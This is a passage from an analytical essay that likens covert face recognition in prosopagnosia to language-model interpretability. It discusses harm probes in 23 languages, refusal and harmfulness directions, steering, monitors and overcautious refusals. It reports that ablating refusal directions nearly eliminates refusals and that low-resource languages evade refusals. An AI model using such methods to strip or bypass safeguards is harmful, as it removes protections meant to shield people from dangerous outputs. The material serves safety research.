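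Farah attributes this to the learned connections that survive damage. An untrained network has only random connections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Redford's face normally sends 10 units of support to his name, and naming him requires 6. If damage leaves only 2, the network can't name him. If each lesson adds 1 unit, the network needs four lessons to learn the true pair, but six to learn a false pair that starts from 0. The 2 remaining units can also speed up or slow down a response to a printed name, which reaches the network by an undamaged route.

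Healthy people show a similar effect. Wallace and Farah taught volunteers to pair faces with names, waited six months for them to forget, and found that they relearned the old pairs faster. Presumably their knowledge had faded rather than become disconnected from awareness.

### Is the visual stage really damaged?

The network shows that covert recognition does not require an intact face system, but patients may still have one, since Burton and colleagues' partial disconnection can also explain the results of the indirect tests.

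Provoked recognition is evidence against a complete disconnection between face recognition and awareness. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) describes PV, who could not name any of eight faces she saw together. Told that all eight people had the same profession, she said that they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details about the eighth. She said these were the first faces she had recognized in 15 years. The same prompt worked for actors but not for singers or television personalities, and she then failed to recognize any of the faces individually. A hint about profession should not have let her pick out individuals if the link to awareness had been completely cut, but it could have added enough support to a weak remaining signal to make some names available.

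Pitcher and colleagues tried a different prompt with a patient called Herschel, showing him several photographs of the same person together. In his first session, he failed to recognize six of the ten famous people from any single photograph, but identified three of those six from the groups. He never claimed to know an unfamiliar face, so he was probably not guessing. However, he had longer to look at the groups, which stayed on the screen until he answered, while single photographs disappeared after three seconds.

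Provoked recognition can't distinguish a partly damaged visual stage from a partial disconnection after it. *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia* (Barton, Duchaine and Albonico, 2024) provides more direct evidence from 23 patients. To test perception, the researchers asked, for example, which of three faces had an altered distance between the eyes. To test memory for faces without showing any, they asked patients to imagine celebrities' faces and answer questions about them.

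Patients whose damage was limited to the occipitotemporal region, towards the back and underside of the brain, perceived facial shape poorly but had little or no trouble imagining faces. Two patients with damage further forward in the temporal lobes had the opposite problem. This separates poor access from poor storage more convincingly than the five criteria do, because imagery is a second way to reach the same memories. The occipitotemporal patients apparently still had the memories but could not perceive faces well enough to retrieve them, much as Farah and colleagues proposed. Some patients with damage only to the right anterior temporal lobe did fairly well on both tests, so a disconnection may explain their cases better.

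Patients with severe prosopagnosia may be slightly better than chance at picking the familiar face from a pair, which both simulations have trouble explaining. Researchers usually say that these patients perform at chance, but Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition*, collected scores from ten of them and found that nine were above 50%, with an average of 55.5%. One patient was counted as performing at chance after choosing correctly on 10 of 16 trials, but 16 trials are far too few to detect a small ability. The pooled evidence isn't strong either, because it is significant only on a one-sided test. If the ability is real, Burton and colleagues' model can't explain it, because activity below the recognition threshold doesn't affect that decision. In Farah and colleagues' network, a difference in settling speed might support the choice,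 but it disappears at levels of damage where other covert effects remain.

Stone and Valentine suggest that patients may be choosing the face they like. In an experiment by Greve and Bauer, a patient saw pairs of faces and had studied one face in each pair earlier. He chose the studied face about 70% of the time when asked which face he preferred, but only 53% of the time when asked which one he had studied.

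### The opposite pattern in frontal patients

*Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (1995) describes four patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They recognized familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones. An emotional response to faces may therefore be partly separate from knowing whose they are.

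The frontal and prosopagnosic patients together meet the crossover condition. This rules out the explanation that the skin response is only an easier test of the same ability, requiring less information about the face than naming does.

The paper concludes that separate, parallel systems process the emotional value of a face and the facts about the person. This fits an earlier proposal by Bauer that a second visual pathway supports emotional responses to faces without awareness. However, a single visual stage that feeds both responses could also produce the double dissociation. Suppose naming a face requires 60% of that stage's normal signal, while the skin response requires only 20%. A prosopagnosic patient with 30% left will show the skin response but be unable to name the face. A frontal patient with a normal visual signal and a damaged emotional system will name the face but show no skin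 response. The frontal patients therefore show that the skin response depends on something that recognition does not require, but they do not show that the visual stage is intact in prosopagnosia.

A separate emotional system also can't easily explain the results of the other indirect tests. A feeling that Robert Redford's face is familiar would not make it easier to learn to pair the face with his name than with "Harrison Ford", since both names are famous, and it would not indicate whether the face belongs to an actor or a politician. Those effects require some surviving information about the particular person.

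## Does the model represent the difference but fail to act on it?

Language models can show something like covert recognition, when a probe identifies a request as harmful but the model answers it anyway. A weakened signal may be enough to cause this, as it was in Farah and colleagues' network, so the probe result doesn't establish that the knowledge is intact but disconnected from behavior.

### Harmful requests in 23 languages

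Aziz and colleagues gave three open models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by how much of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, is in each one. Ten high-resource languages, such as English, Polish and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of it. Six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%, and the other seven fall in between. The test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language, and another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

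On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource languages.

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages alone and used it to score requests in all 23. This direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and the weakest results were far above 0.5. In several combinations of model and language, the AUC was high but the model refused few harmful requests.

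Removing the direction in the high-resource languages cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in the Qwen model and below 15% in the other two. Adding it restored refusals in many low-resource settings. Aziz and colleagues conclude that most of these failures are "action failures", in which the models represent the harm but don't reliably refuse.

They also built a fix that used a simple classifier to label each request as harmful or harmless. They trained the classifier on activations from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The fix strengthened the harmfulness direction if the label was "harmful" and suppressed it otherwise. The table shows the average results for the six low-resource languages, with the high-resource languages for comparison.

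| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource | Harmful refused after repair | Harmless refused after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% | 62.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% | 90.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% | 48.0% | 6.5% |

The gap between the two refusal rates widened in all 18 combinations of model and low-resource language, so the activations contain useful information that the models' own refusals don't fully reflect.

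### One signal and a fixed threshold

Harmful requests also had lower harmfulness scores in the low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues offer this as part of the explanation, but it may be enough to explain the failure without a disconnection between representing harmfulness and acting on it.

Suppose a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 1.5. In English, harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3. In Swahili, the averages are −0.8 and 1.2. All the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, then

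$$\text{refusal rate} = \Phi(\mu - 1.5), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score for the kind of request in question.

| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Swahili | −0.8 | 1.2 | 38% | 1% | 0.92 |

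The model refuses requests that score above 1.5 in both English and Swahili. That threshold suits English, but a typical harmful request in Swahili falls below it, even though it scores two points higher than a typical harmless one. The model therefore refuses far fewer harmful requests in Swahili, while the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, barely changes.

Lowering the Swahili threshold to 0.2 would raise refusals of harmful requests to 84%, but the model would also refuse 16% of harmless ones. It would still do worse than in English because the two averages are closer together in Swahili. So the invented model has a slightly weaker signal and a badly placed threshold. Its refusals depend on the score throughout, so there is no representation that it fails to use.

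### How well does the threshold explanation fit?

Several results are what a badly placed threshold would produce. The Qwen model needed more of the harmfulness direction to reach its highest refusal rate in the lower-resource languages, as expected if requests in those languages start further below the threshold. When the researchers used the direction as a classifier, one or two examples per class from the target language were often enough to improve it by correcting its threshold. The Llama model refused 38.6% of harmful and 0.8% of harmless requests in Swahili, almost exactly the rates in the second row of the invented example.

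A downward shift in the scores explains refusals of harmless requests less well. It should make them rarer, but they rose from about 1% in the high-resource languages to about 10% in the low-resource ones. Part of the rise is probably the judge's error. People checked 600 of the low-resource replies and found 473 that were not refusals, of which the judge had labeled 32 (7%) as refusals. That error can't account for the Qwen model's results in Yoruba, where it refused 39.8% of harmless requests. The model may have been too weak in Yoruba to interpret the requests.

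The failures that remained after the repair differed between models. In the Gemma model, only 6.3% were requests that the classifier had caught and whose signal the system had boosted; the classifier had missed the rest. The figure was 50.3% in the Llama model and 67.8% in the Qwen model. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests to the Qwen model, but 52.1% of all harmful requests had their signal boosted and were still not refused. A single score with a single refusal threshold doesn't easily explain these failures. Aziz and colleagues had chosen the size of the boost from the range of scores in the high-resource languages, so it should have raised many of these requests to a level at which the model refuses in English.

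However, the judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. On the Amharic questions in a multilingual version of MMLU, the Qwen model scored 26.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Some of its apparent answers to harmful requests may therefore have been nonsense, which would reflect poor Amharic rather than a failure to act on harm it had detected.

This objection applies less to a test on harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages, if the models write those languages better than Amharic. Without intervention, the models refused 6.0% to 16.2% of the requests. When the researchers strengthened the direction for every request, refusals rose to 92.7% for the Gemma model, 71.5% for Qwen and 62.4% for Llama. More than a third of the requests to Llama still got no refusal. The model may fail at a step after the harm signal, but the boost may also have been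 too small for some requests, or the direction may capture only part of what makes the model refuse. Some requests also concerned milder harms, such as relying too much on a chatbot, which may not call for a refusal in any language.

The direction may also represent topic rather than harm. The harmful requests came from collections designed to test refusals and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic, which was also the problem with Schwarz's probes. A model might recognize that a Khmer sentence is about hacking without recognizing that it asks for help with a crime, and the AUC would still be high. In that case, the failure would come from a feature the model hadn't learned.

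Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on two other collections of harmful requests, and the best classifier for the Gemma model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless requests) of 0.93 on one and 0.90 on the other. But the harmless requests still came from the original source. The classifiers did worst on categories such as privacy leaks and misinformation, where the wording reveals less about whether a request is harmful. The researchers would need matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the low-resource languages to separate harm from topic.

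### What would show a disconnection?

If a single score determines refusal, the model should be equally likely to refuse an English request and a Swahili request with the same score. Suppose it refuses 95% of English requests that score 2 and only 40% of Swahili requests that score 2. The lower average score in Swahili can't explain this gap, because the requests being compared all have the same score, so something after the score must differ between the languages.

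Measurement error would produce some difference in refusals even without a disconnection, because requests with the same measured score can have different true scores. In the invented example, suppose that a fifth of the variance in the scores is measurement error. English harmful requests that score 2 are below their average of 3, so their true scores are on average a little higher, at 2.2. Swahili harmful requests that score 2 are above their average of 1.2, so their true scores are on average a little lower, at 1.84. Only a large difference in refusals would therefore be convincing.

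A selective rescue would be further evidence that the model represents the difference but fails to act on it. Adding the same amount to every harmfulness score has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so the model refuses more requests of every kind. Restoring a lost connection should increase the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests more than harmless ones, so that ranking requests by this tendency separates the two better than before. Researchers should check that a random direction of the same strength does not have this effect, as they did when they tried to reverse aphasia-like lesions.

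The repair by Aziz and colleagues was selective, but their classifier determined which requests had refusal strengthened. They had in effect built a new connection from the activations to refusal, so its success doesn't show that an old one was broken. They also compared their classifier with one based on a random direction, which did worse in all three models whenever both had examples from the target language, but this didn't test whether random steering would also produce refusals.

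### Measuring the preference behind an answer

A more direct test is to measure how strongly the model leans towards each answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did this with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it the premises of an argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a small change, such as a negation, that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200.

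A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument that were not in its training data, but the model answered "yes" every time. The disconnection is less severe than these results suggest, because validity still affected the model's scores for the two answers. Villuri and colleagues found that the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" tended to be higher when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.887. This difference was always positive, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above the point at which the answer would switch to "no".

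Moving that threshold, which required fitting only one number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to about 82%. The examples moved the average difference almost exactly to the switching point and largely preserved the order of the conclusions (rank correlation 0.79).

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to tell apart three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information:

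| Does a probe separate the cases? | Does the model's preference separate them? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Yes | No | The information does not reach the answer |
| No | No | The probe finds no information that could reach it |

Only the middle row describes a model that represents the difference but fails to act on it. The small model belongs mainly in the top row, although its probe did somewhat better than its preference, with an AUC 0.076 higher. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was only 0.008.

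Villuri and colleagues also found a case that fits the bottom row. The small model had to follow four to six moves on a grid and judge a statement about the final position. It again always answered "yes", but this time the AUC was only 0.581 for the probe and 0.538 for the preference. On easier problems with two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.704 and 0.587. The method therefore doesn't find hidden knowledge every time a model fails.

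The tasks were artificial, and the probe's success on the logic problems was not entirely due to logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still identify which conclusions had been valid, with an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered sentences were less plausible in themselves.

The equivalent measurement for safety would compare how likely a model is to begin its reply by refusing and how likely it is to begin by complying. If the difference between these probabilities separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili as well as a probe does, the problem would be the model's threshold for refusing. Aziz and colleagues scored whole replies as refusals or non-refusals, so their results can't show whether the threshold is the problem.

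A probe score alone is a poor guide to a model's behavior because it can stay the same while the behavior gets much worse. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the AUC of a probe for errors in a model's work changed by less than 0.004 between two ways of running the same model. But the model's accuracy on problems with a deliberately inserted error was 27.9% one way and 1.2% the other.

### Emotions that speech models don't report

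A wrong threshold explains much less in speech language models. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested whether five such models could tell if a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, using two collections of recordings. Across the ten combinations of model and collection, the models were right 47.4% of the time on average, while linear probes on their activations at the moment of answering were right 75.2% of the time.

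To find out where the information was lost, the researchers also trained a classifier on only the scores that each model gave to the four options. This classifier could correct a bias towards one option or reweight the scores. Averaged over the ten combinations, it recovered about 10 points of the 28-percentage-point gap between the answers and the probes. The other 18 points came from information in the activations that was missing from the option scores.

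The proportions varied widely. On one collection, the model Phi-4-MM gave the right answer 27.9% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best rule for its option scores reached 35.4% and a probe reached 72.2%, so adjusting its thresholds would have helped very little.

Peng and Nuchged then tested whether the decodable information influenced the model's answers. They took pairs of recordings in which the same person said the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the activations from one into the other. Copying directions that the model's output step uses to score the four options changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than copying random directions did. They also copied directions that a probe could use to decode emotion but that the output step does not use. This changed the answer at most 2 points more often than the random control,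 and it significantly shifted answers towards the copied emotion in only one of the ten combinations.

The audio case is much closer to a true disconnection than the logic problems are. The information is present, and a different kind of change to the same part of the network does alter the answer. The information may never have been connected to the answer, because training a model to produce text does little to make it use everything its audio component detects.

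The experiment does not rule out a weak influence, because the researchers copied only four directions at a time and emotion may be spread over many more. In the one combination with a significant effect, they also made the change at other depths. At one of these, it moved the option scores towards the copied emotion, but usually not far enough to change which option came first, so a weak signal was part of the problem even here.

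### Wrong facts with a readable right answer

Comparing edits with random ones, as the speech experiment did, can still mislead when the edit itself supplies the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), a study of wrong answers to factual questions, is an example.

The researchers asked eight models 500 questions each, such as where a person was born. Each model failed to rank the first token of the right answer highest on between 358 and 426 of them. The researchers then tried to read the right answer from the middle layers, and counted it as readable only if it scored higher than up to eight other answers of the same type. It was readable in 23% to 42% of the failures when they applied the model's own output step to those layers, and in 27% to 31% when they used a trained probe. For a control probe trained on random labels, the figure was 10% to 15%.

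Next, they increased the activation's support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes. This put the right answer first in 83% to 92% of the failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. This seems to be the kind of selective rescue that would reveal a broken connection.

But the edit worked whether or not the answer had been readable. When Ruscio and Thompson matched failures where the answer was readable with failures where it wasn't, by how far the right answer was behind, the edit was 7 to 16 points less likely to correct the readable ones. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, so its success shows that the output step responds to support for an answer, but is little evidence of whether the model had that answer available. The repair for low-resource languages has the same limitation, because adding a harmfulness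 direction could make a model refuse a request it had never represented as harmful.

A useful extra control is therefore to make the same edit in cases where the probe doesn't detect the difference. If the edit corrects the model's behavior equally well there, its success isn't evidence that the model already had the information.

After the edit, the first token was right in most cases, but only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were correct.

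In another of their experiments, the researchers did not have to supply the answer. They searched for questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another, and found 18 to 45 pairs per model. Copying activations from the successful version into the failing one put the right answer first in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying them from a different question did so in at most 12%. The models could therefore produce these facts under the right conditions, much as PV could name politicians' faces once she knew that they shared a profession. The experiment can't show whether, in the failing version, the model represented the fact too weakly to answer correctly or never retrieved it.

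### Answers that run the wrong way

A badly placed threshold can make a model give the same answer to every request, but it can't make the model more inclined to answer "harmful" for harmless requests than for harmful ones. If the model shows that reversal, something other than the threshold must be wrong.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found reversals of this kind. He compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with the versions their developers had trained further to be assistants (*post-training*). The models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock calculated $d'$ from how strongly a model leaned towards "AI" for each text, so a negative value means that it leaned towards "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

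Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own preferences were mostly near zero, and some were clearly negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen model on newspaper passages. Post-training lowered $d'$ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56).

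The authorship results fit an unlearned feature at least as well as they fit the title's description of these texts as "represented but misread". A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes may have been picking up vocabulary. Laubrock's probe, trained on newspaper passages, sorted chat messages the wrong way round in the Gemma and Qwen models. The models seem to encode many features of style, and which of them point to an AI depends on the kind of text. Nothing suggests that the models had learned a general feature for "written by an AI" and then failed to use it.

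A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to one base model's training. The model's $d'$ was 4.28 on new texts from the same source and 2.18 on the newspaper passages, compared with 0.13 and −0.06 when the labels were random. On chat messages it was −0.58, worse than with random labels. The model had learned from the examples which features to rely on in news, and relying on them in chats led to errors.

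Laubrock also tested statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes identified the true ones perfectly in all six base models, but the preferences of two of these models were much less accurate, with a $d'$ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, their scores rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and the maximum of 4.54 for Apertus.

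The probe could have succeeded even if the model had not combined each fact with the negation, so this is a less clear case of an unread representation than it seems. Every statement in the set contained "not", so a probe could learn that a statement is false if the city and the country belong together. The model would only need to represent whether they do. Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without "not", and it ordered the negated statements the wrong way round in both base models (−1.28 and −1.43), which supports this reading. A better test would train one linear probe on a mixture of both kinds of statement, because that probe could succeed only if the model had combined the fact with the negation.

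Copying activations between the two versions of each model gives better evidence. Laubrock ran the same statement through the base model and the fine-tuned one, then replaced some of the base model's activations with the fine-tuned model's. In OLMo 2, replacing only the activations at the words of the statement produced up to 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning, with the rest of the network unchanged. The base model's later layers could evidently use a good representation of a negated statement, so the base model lacked the representation itself, which is closer to an unlearned feature.

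In Apertus, the same replacement achieved at most 23% of the improvement. Replacing the activations at the few words *after* the statement, where the model prepares its answer, achieved 96% by the tenth of 32 layers. Apparently, the base model's representation of the statement was almost adequate, and fine-tuning mainly changed how the model used it. Of the text-only examples here, this is the closest to a representation that the model has but doesn't use, although Apertus may also have learned to combine the fact with the negation at those later words. The two models probably had different faults, even though they had the same symptom and the same perfect probe score.

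Developers could run the same experiment on refusals. They could train a model on harmful and harmless requests in Swahili until it refuses the right ones, then copy activations from this version into the original. If activations from the words of a harmful request were enough to make the original refuse, it probably had a poor representation of the harm. If only activations from the words after the request had this effect, the problem would more likely be in how the original used its representation. Developers should also run the procedure on harmless requests, because activations copied from an overcautious retrained model could make the original more likely to refuse any request.

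## Is the feature entangled with another one?

An overcautious model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because its harm signal also responds to violent words. Researchers would call the two features entangled, but they use that word for at least four situations:

- *Correlated features*: harm and violent words usually occur together in the training data, so the model learns one signal that responds to both.
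- *Overlapping directions*: the model has a signal for each feature, but the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart in activation space, so a change along one shifts the reading along the other.
- *Shared downstream computation*: the signals are separate, but a later step, such as the one that produces "I can't help with that", uses both.
- *Shared component*: the same attention head or layer carries both signals, although neither affects the other.

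An ablation can impair two behaviors together in all four situations, but the representation of harm is entangled only when features are correlated or directions overlap. In the other two situations, that representation may be fine, and training the model to separate harm from violent words would address the wrong problem.

### When two directions overlap

Suppose a model encodes harmful content along a direction $u$ and its own lack of knowledge along a direction $v$. Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.6, which means an angle of about 53 degrees. A question that the model can't answer, but which is otherwise harmless, has the activation $h = b\,v$, where $b$ is the strength of the lack-of-knowledge signal. Removing the harm direction changes this to

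$$h' = b\,v - u\,(u^{\top} b\,v) = b\,(v - 0.6\,u)$$

and a later layer that reads along $v$ now gets

$$v^{\top} h' = b\,(1 - 0.6^2) = 0.64\,b$$

If the harm direction and another feature's direction $v$ have a cosine of 0.6, removing either one also removes 36% of the other's signal. The loss is always the square of the cosine, so it falls to about 6% at a cosine of 0.25 and 1% at 0.1.

The two behaviors need not be symmetric, because each has its own threshold. Suppose both signals normally have a strength of 1, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The model declines a question when the lack-of-knowledge reading is above 0.5, and refuses a request when the harm reading is above 0.8.

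| Direction removed | Harmful requests refused | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 100% |
| Harm | 0% | 82% |
| Lack of knowledge | 14% | 0% |

A researcher who removed only the harm direction would find that refusals of harmful requests disappeared while the other behavior mostly survived, and might report that the two are separate. If the researcher instead removed only the lack-of-knowledge direction, both behaviors would collapse, and the report might be that they are entangled. The table also meets the crossover condition, which correctly indicates that the model has two signals but doesn't show that they are independent.

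The angle can overstate or understate entanglement. Later layers may read a feature along a different direction from the one that encodes it. If they read lack of knowledge along $v - 0.6u$, which is perpendicular to $u$, removing $u$ doesn't change the reading. Perpendicular directions can also interact in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one refusal direction changed how strongly later activations aligned with another that was perpendicular to it. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, *representational independence*, under which removing one direction must not change the activations' alignment with the other at any layer.

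### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues, whose steering experiment distinguished harmfulness from refusal, took the two directions from different places in the prompt. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction, where activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. They took the refusal direction from the last of the fixed tokens that end a chat prompt and mark the start of the model's reply. There, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful instructions that the model went on to answer tended to lie closer to other harmful instructions at the first position and closer to harmless ones at the second.

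The two directions had a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, so overlap could explain a loss of about 1%. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports similarly low overlap in a multilingual model, where the change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. This change was largest in late layers, while harm was easiest to read in the middle layers.

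The steering experiment alone shows a single dissociation, because both directions caused refusals but only the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about harm. The crossover condition also requires the refusal direction to cause more refusals than the harmfulness direction, and the argument doesn't rely on any such difference. A skeptic could reply that both directions affect the same feature, that the harmfulness direction affects it more strongly, and that changing an answer takes a stronger effect than triggering a refusal.

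The skeptic would have trouble explaining another result from Zhao and colleagues, who had models answer "Certainly" if an instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. When the instruction was harmful, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction is therefore strong enough to change an answer. Both directions increase refusals, but the harmfulness direction makes "Certainly" more likely and the refusal direction makes it less likely. This is close to the reversed association that Dunn and Kirsner described, so there are probably at least two processes here, although the refusals and some of the answers come from different instructions.

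It is less clear that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it directly triggers words that mean refusal, and "No" is such a word. A push towards "No" would keep the answer about a harmless instruction at "No" even if the model had started to represent the instruction as harmful. A better test would use neutral answers, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, and swap the letters half of the time. If steering along the refusal direction still had no effect, the conclusion that it doesn't affect the judgment would be much safer.

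The harmfulness direction's effect on both measures isn't good evidence of entanglement either. If a model refuses because it has recognized harm, changing the harm signal should change the refusal too. Manipulating only the harm signal therefore can't show whether it is entangled with refusal or causes it.

Reblitz-Richardson asked other models the question about harm. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of a Qwen model's answers. It flipped 23% of a Llama model's answers at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same strength.

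The effect of removing refusal also varied between models. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero, and accuracy on moral judgments changed by only two percentage points. In Llama, that accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The refusal and judgment directions were nearly perpendicular in both models at the point where the reply begins, with a cosine of 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama. A cosine of 0.08 implies a loss of less than 1%, so overlap at that point probably did not impair Llama's judgments. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama bases refusal on broad moral content and commits to refusing in earlier layers, so removing refusal also disturbs the moral content.

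### Harm and refusal in ordinary requests

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so any score that tracks harm will also track refusal, even if the model represents the two separately. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) avoids this problem by using requests on which models disagree.

Suppose model A refuses a set of requests that model B answers, and B refuses another set that A answers. A score that depends only on the request can't agree with both models' decisions. Mishra and colleagues therefore calculated how well A's score predicts A's refusals on the disputed requests, did the same for B, and combined the two AUCs:

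$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

The measure is 0 if both models share one score and 1 if each score perfectly predicts its own model's decisions. For the harmfulness score that Zhao and colleagues had proposed as a safety monitor, the median over 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. For comparison, the probability that a model would open its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. The low value at the end of the instruction supports the claim that harmfulness and refusal are largely separate there. However, the researchers acknowledge that the test would miss a plan to refuse that all the models share, because this would also give a value near 0.

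An ordinary correlation would have made the harmfulness score look entangled with refusal. Among harmful requests, the score at the end of the instruction separated those a model refused from those it answered, with a median AUC of 0.71. But a classifier that used only the words of the request reached 0.62. Any model is more likely to refuse requests that look worse. When Mishra and colleagues compared only requests that the same share of other models had refused, the AUC for the harmfulness score fell to 0.59.

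A harmfulness score that is separate from refusal can still be entangled with another feature, such as how alarming a request sounds. The researchers also tested requests reworded so that harmful ones sounded more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. The original harmfulness score had a median AUC of 0.62 on these requests, and training it on 20 times as many examples raised this only to 0.65. The word-based classifier scored 0.75 with the larger training set. *harmfulness directions in olmo* also warns that such directions can pick up superficial cues in the wording.

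However, when Mishra and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the larger set and read the same token, the probe reached 0.81. The activations contained a better harm signal than the original score had extracted, so at least part of the entanglement was in the researchers' direction rather than in the model.

### Refusing harm and admitting ignorance

A model may decline a request because it is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer. The two replies can look similar, and if they rely on the same mechanism, a developer who reduces excessive refusals could also make the model more likely to invent facts.

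In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared contrasting prompts to find one direction in a Llama model for refusing harmful requests and another for declining questions the model couldn't answer. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.049 across layers and peaked at 0.183, so overlap should account for at most about 3% of either signal. In the strongest test, removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. The model still declined 88% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 82% before, and the difference was not significant.

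This is a large single dissociation, and the threshold explanation doesn't fit it well because there is so little overlap. But the other half of a crossover is missing, because removing the lack-of-knowledge direction only weakly affected the behavior it was supposed to control. That ablation therefore can't show whether safety refusals would survive without the other mechanism.

The ablation had a weak effect even though a probe for this feature was 100% accurate on new examples. The direction may represent whether a question has an answer, while the decision to decline depends on something else. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes such a separation in the same Llama model. Other parts of the model may also have compensated for the ablation.

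Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the geometry. The directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in three ordinary chat models and three versions they had trained further. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, of a private individual, and of two organizations that publish theirs. Each prompt that a model should decline has its own answerable control, and subtracting the control removes much of what the prompts share in topic and format.

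The studies may disagree partly because of how well their prompts were matched. If a study's harmful prompts differ from its unanswerable questions in subject and style, the directions can pick up some of that difference and be less similar as a result. Prompt selection may also matter. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined both problem prompts and answered both controls, and they read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Whether the model will refuse is largely determined by then, so their two directions may be similar because both encode the upcoming refusal. The high cosine would then reflect a shared later stage and be weak evidence about how the model recognizes harm or its own ignorance.

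Son and colleagues also report that the two directions each have a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them, which they take as evidence of a large common component. This projection can be calculated from the cosine between the directions, so it isn't additional evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71 onto that line.

Their transfer test is more informative. A probe trained on harmful requests and their controls was 80% to 86% accurate at telling unanswerable questions from their controls. A probe trained on unanswerable questions and their controls was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful requests. Son and colleagues infer that the safety signal contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share. The angle between the two probe directions is the same whichever way the transfer runs, so it can't explain the asymmetry. But a badly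 placed threshold could, and comparing AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, would show how much of the gap remains.

### One refusal direction or many?

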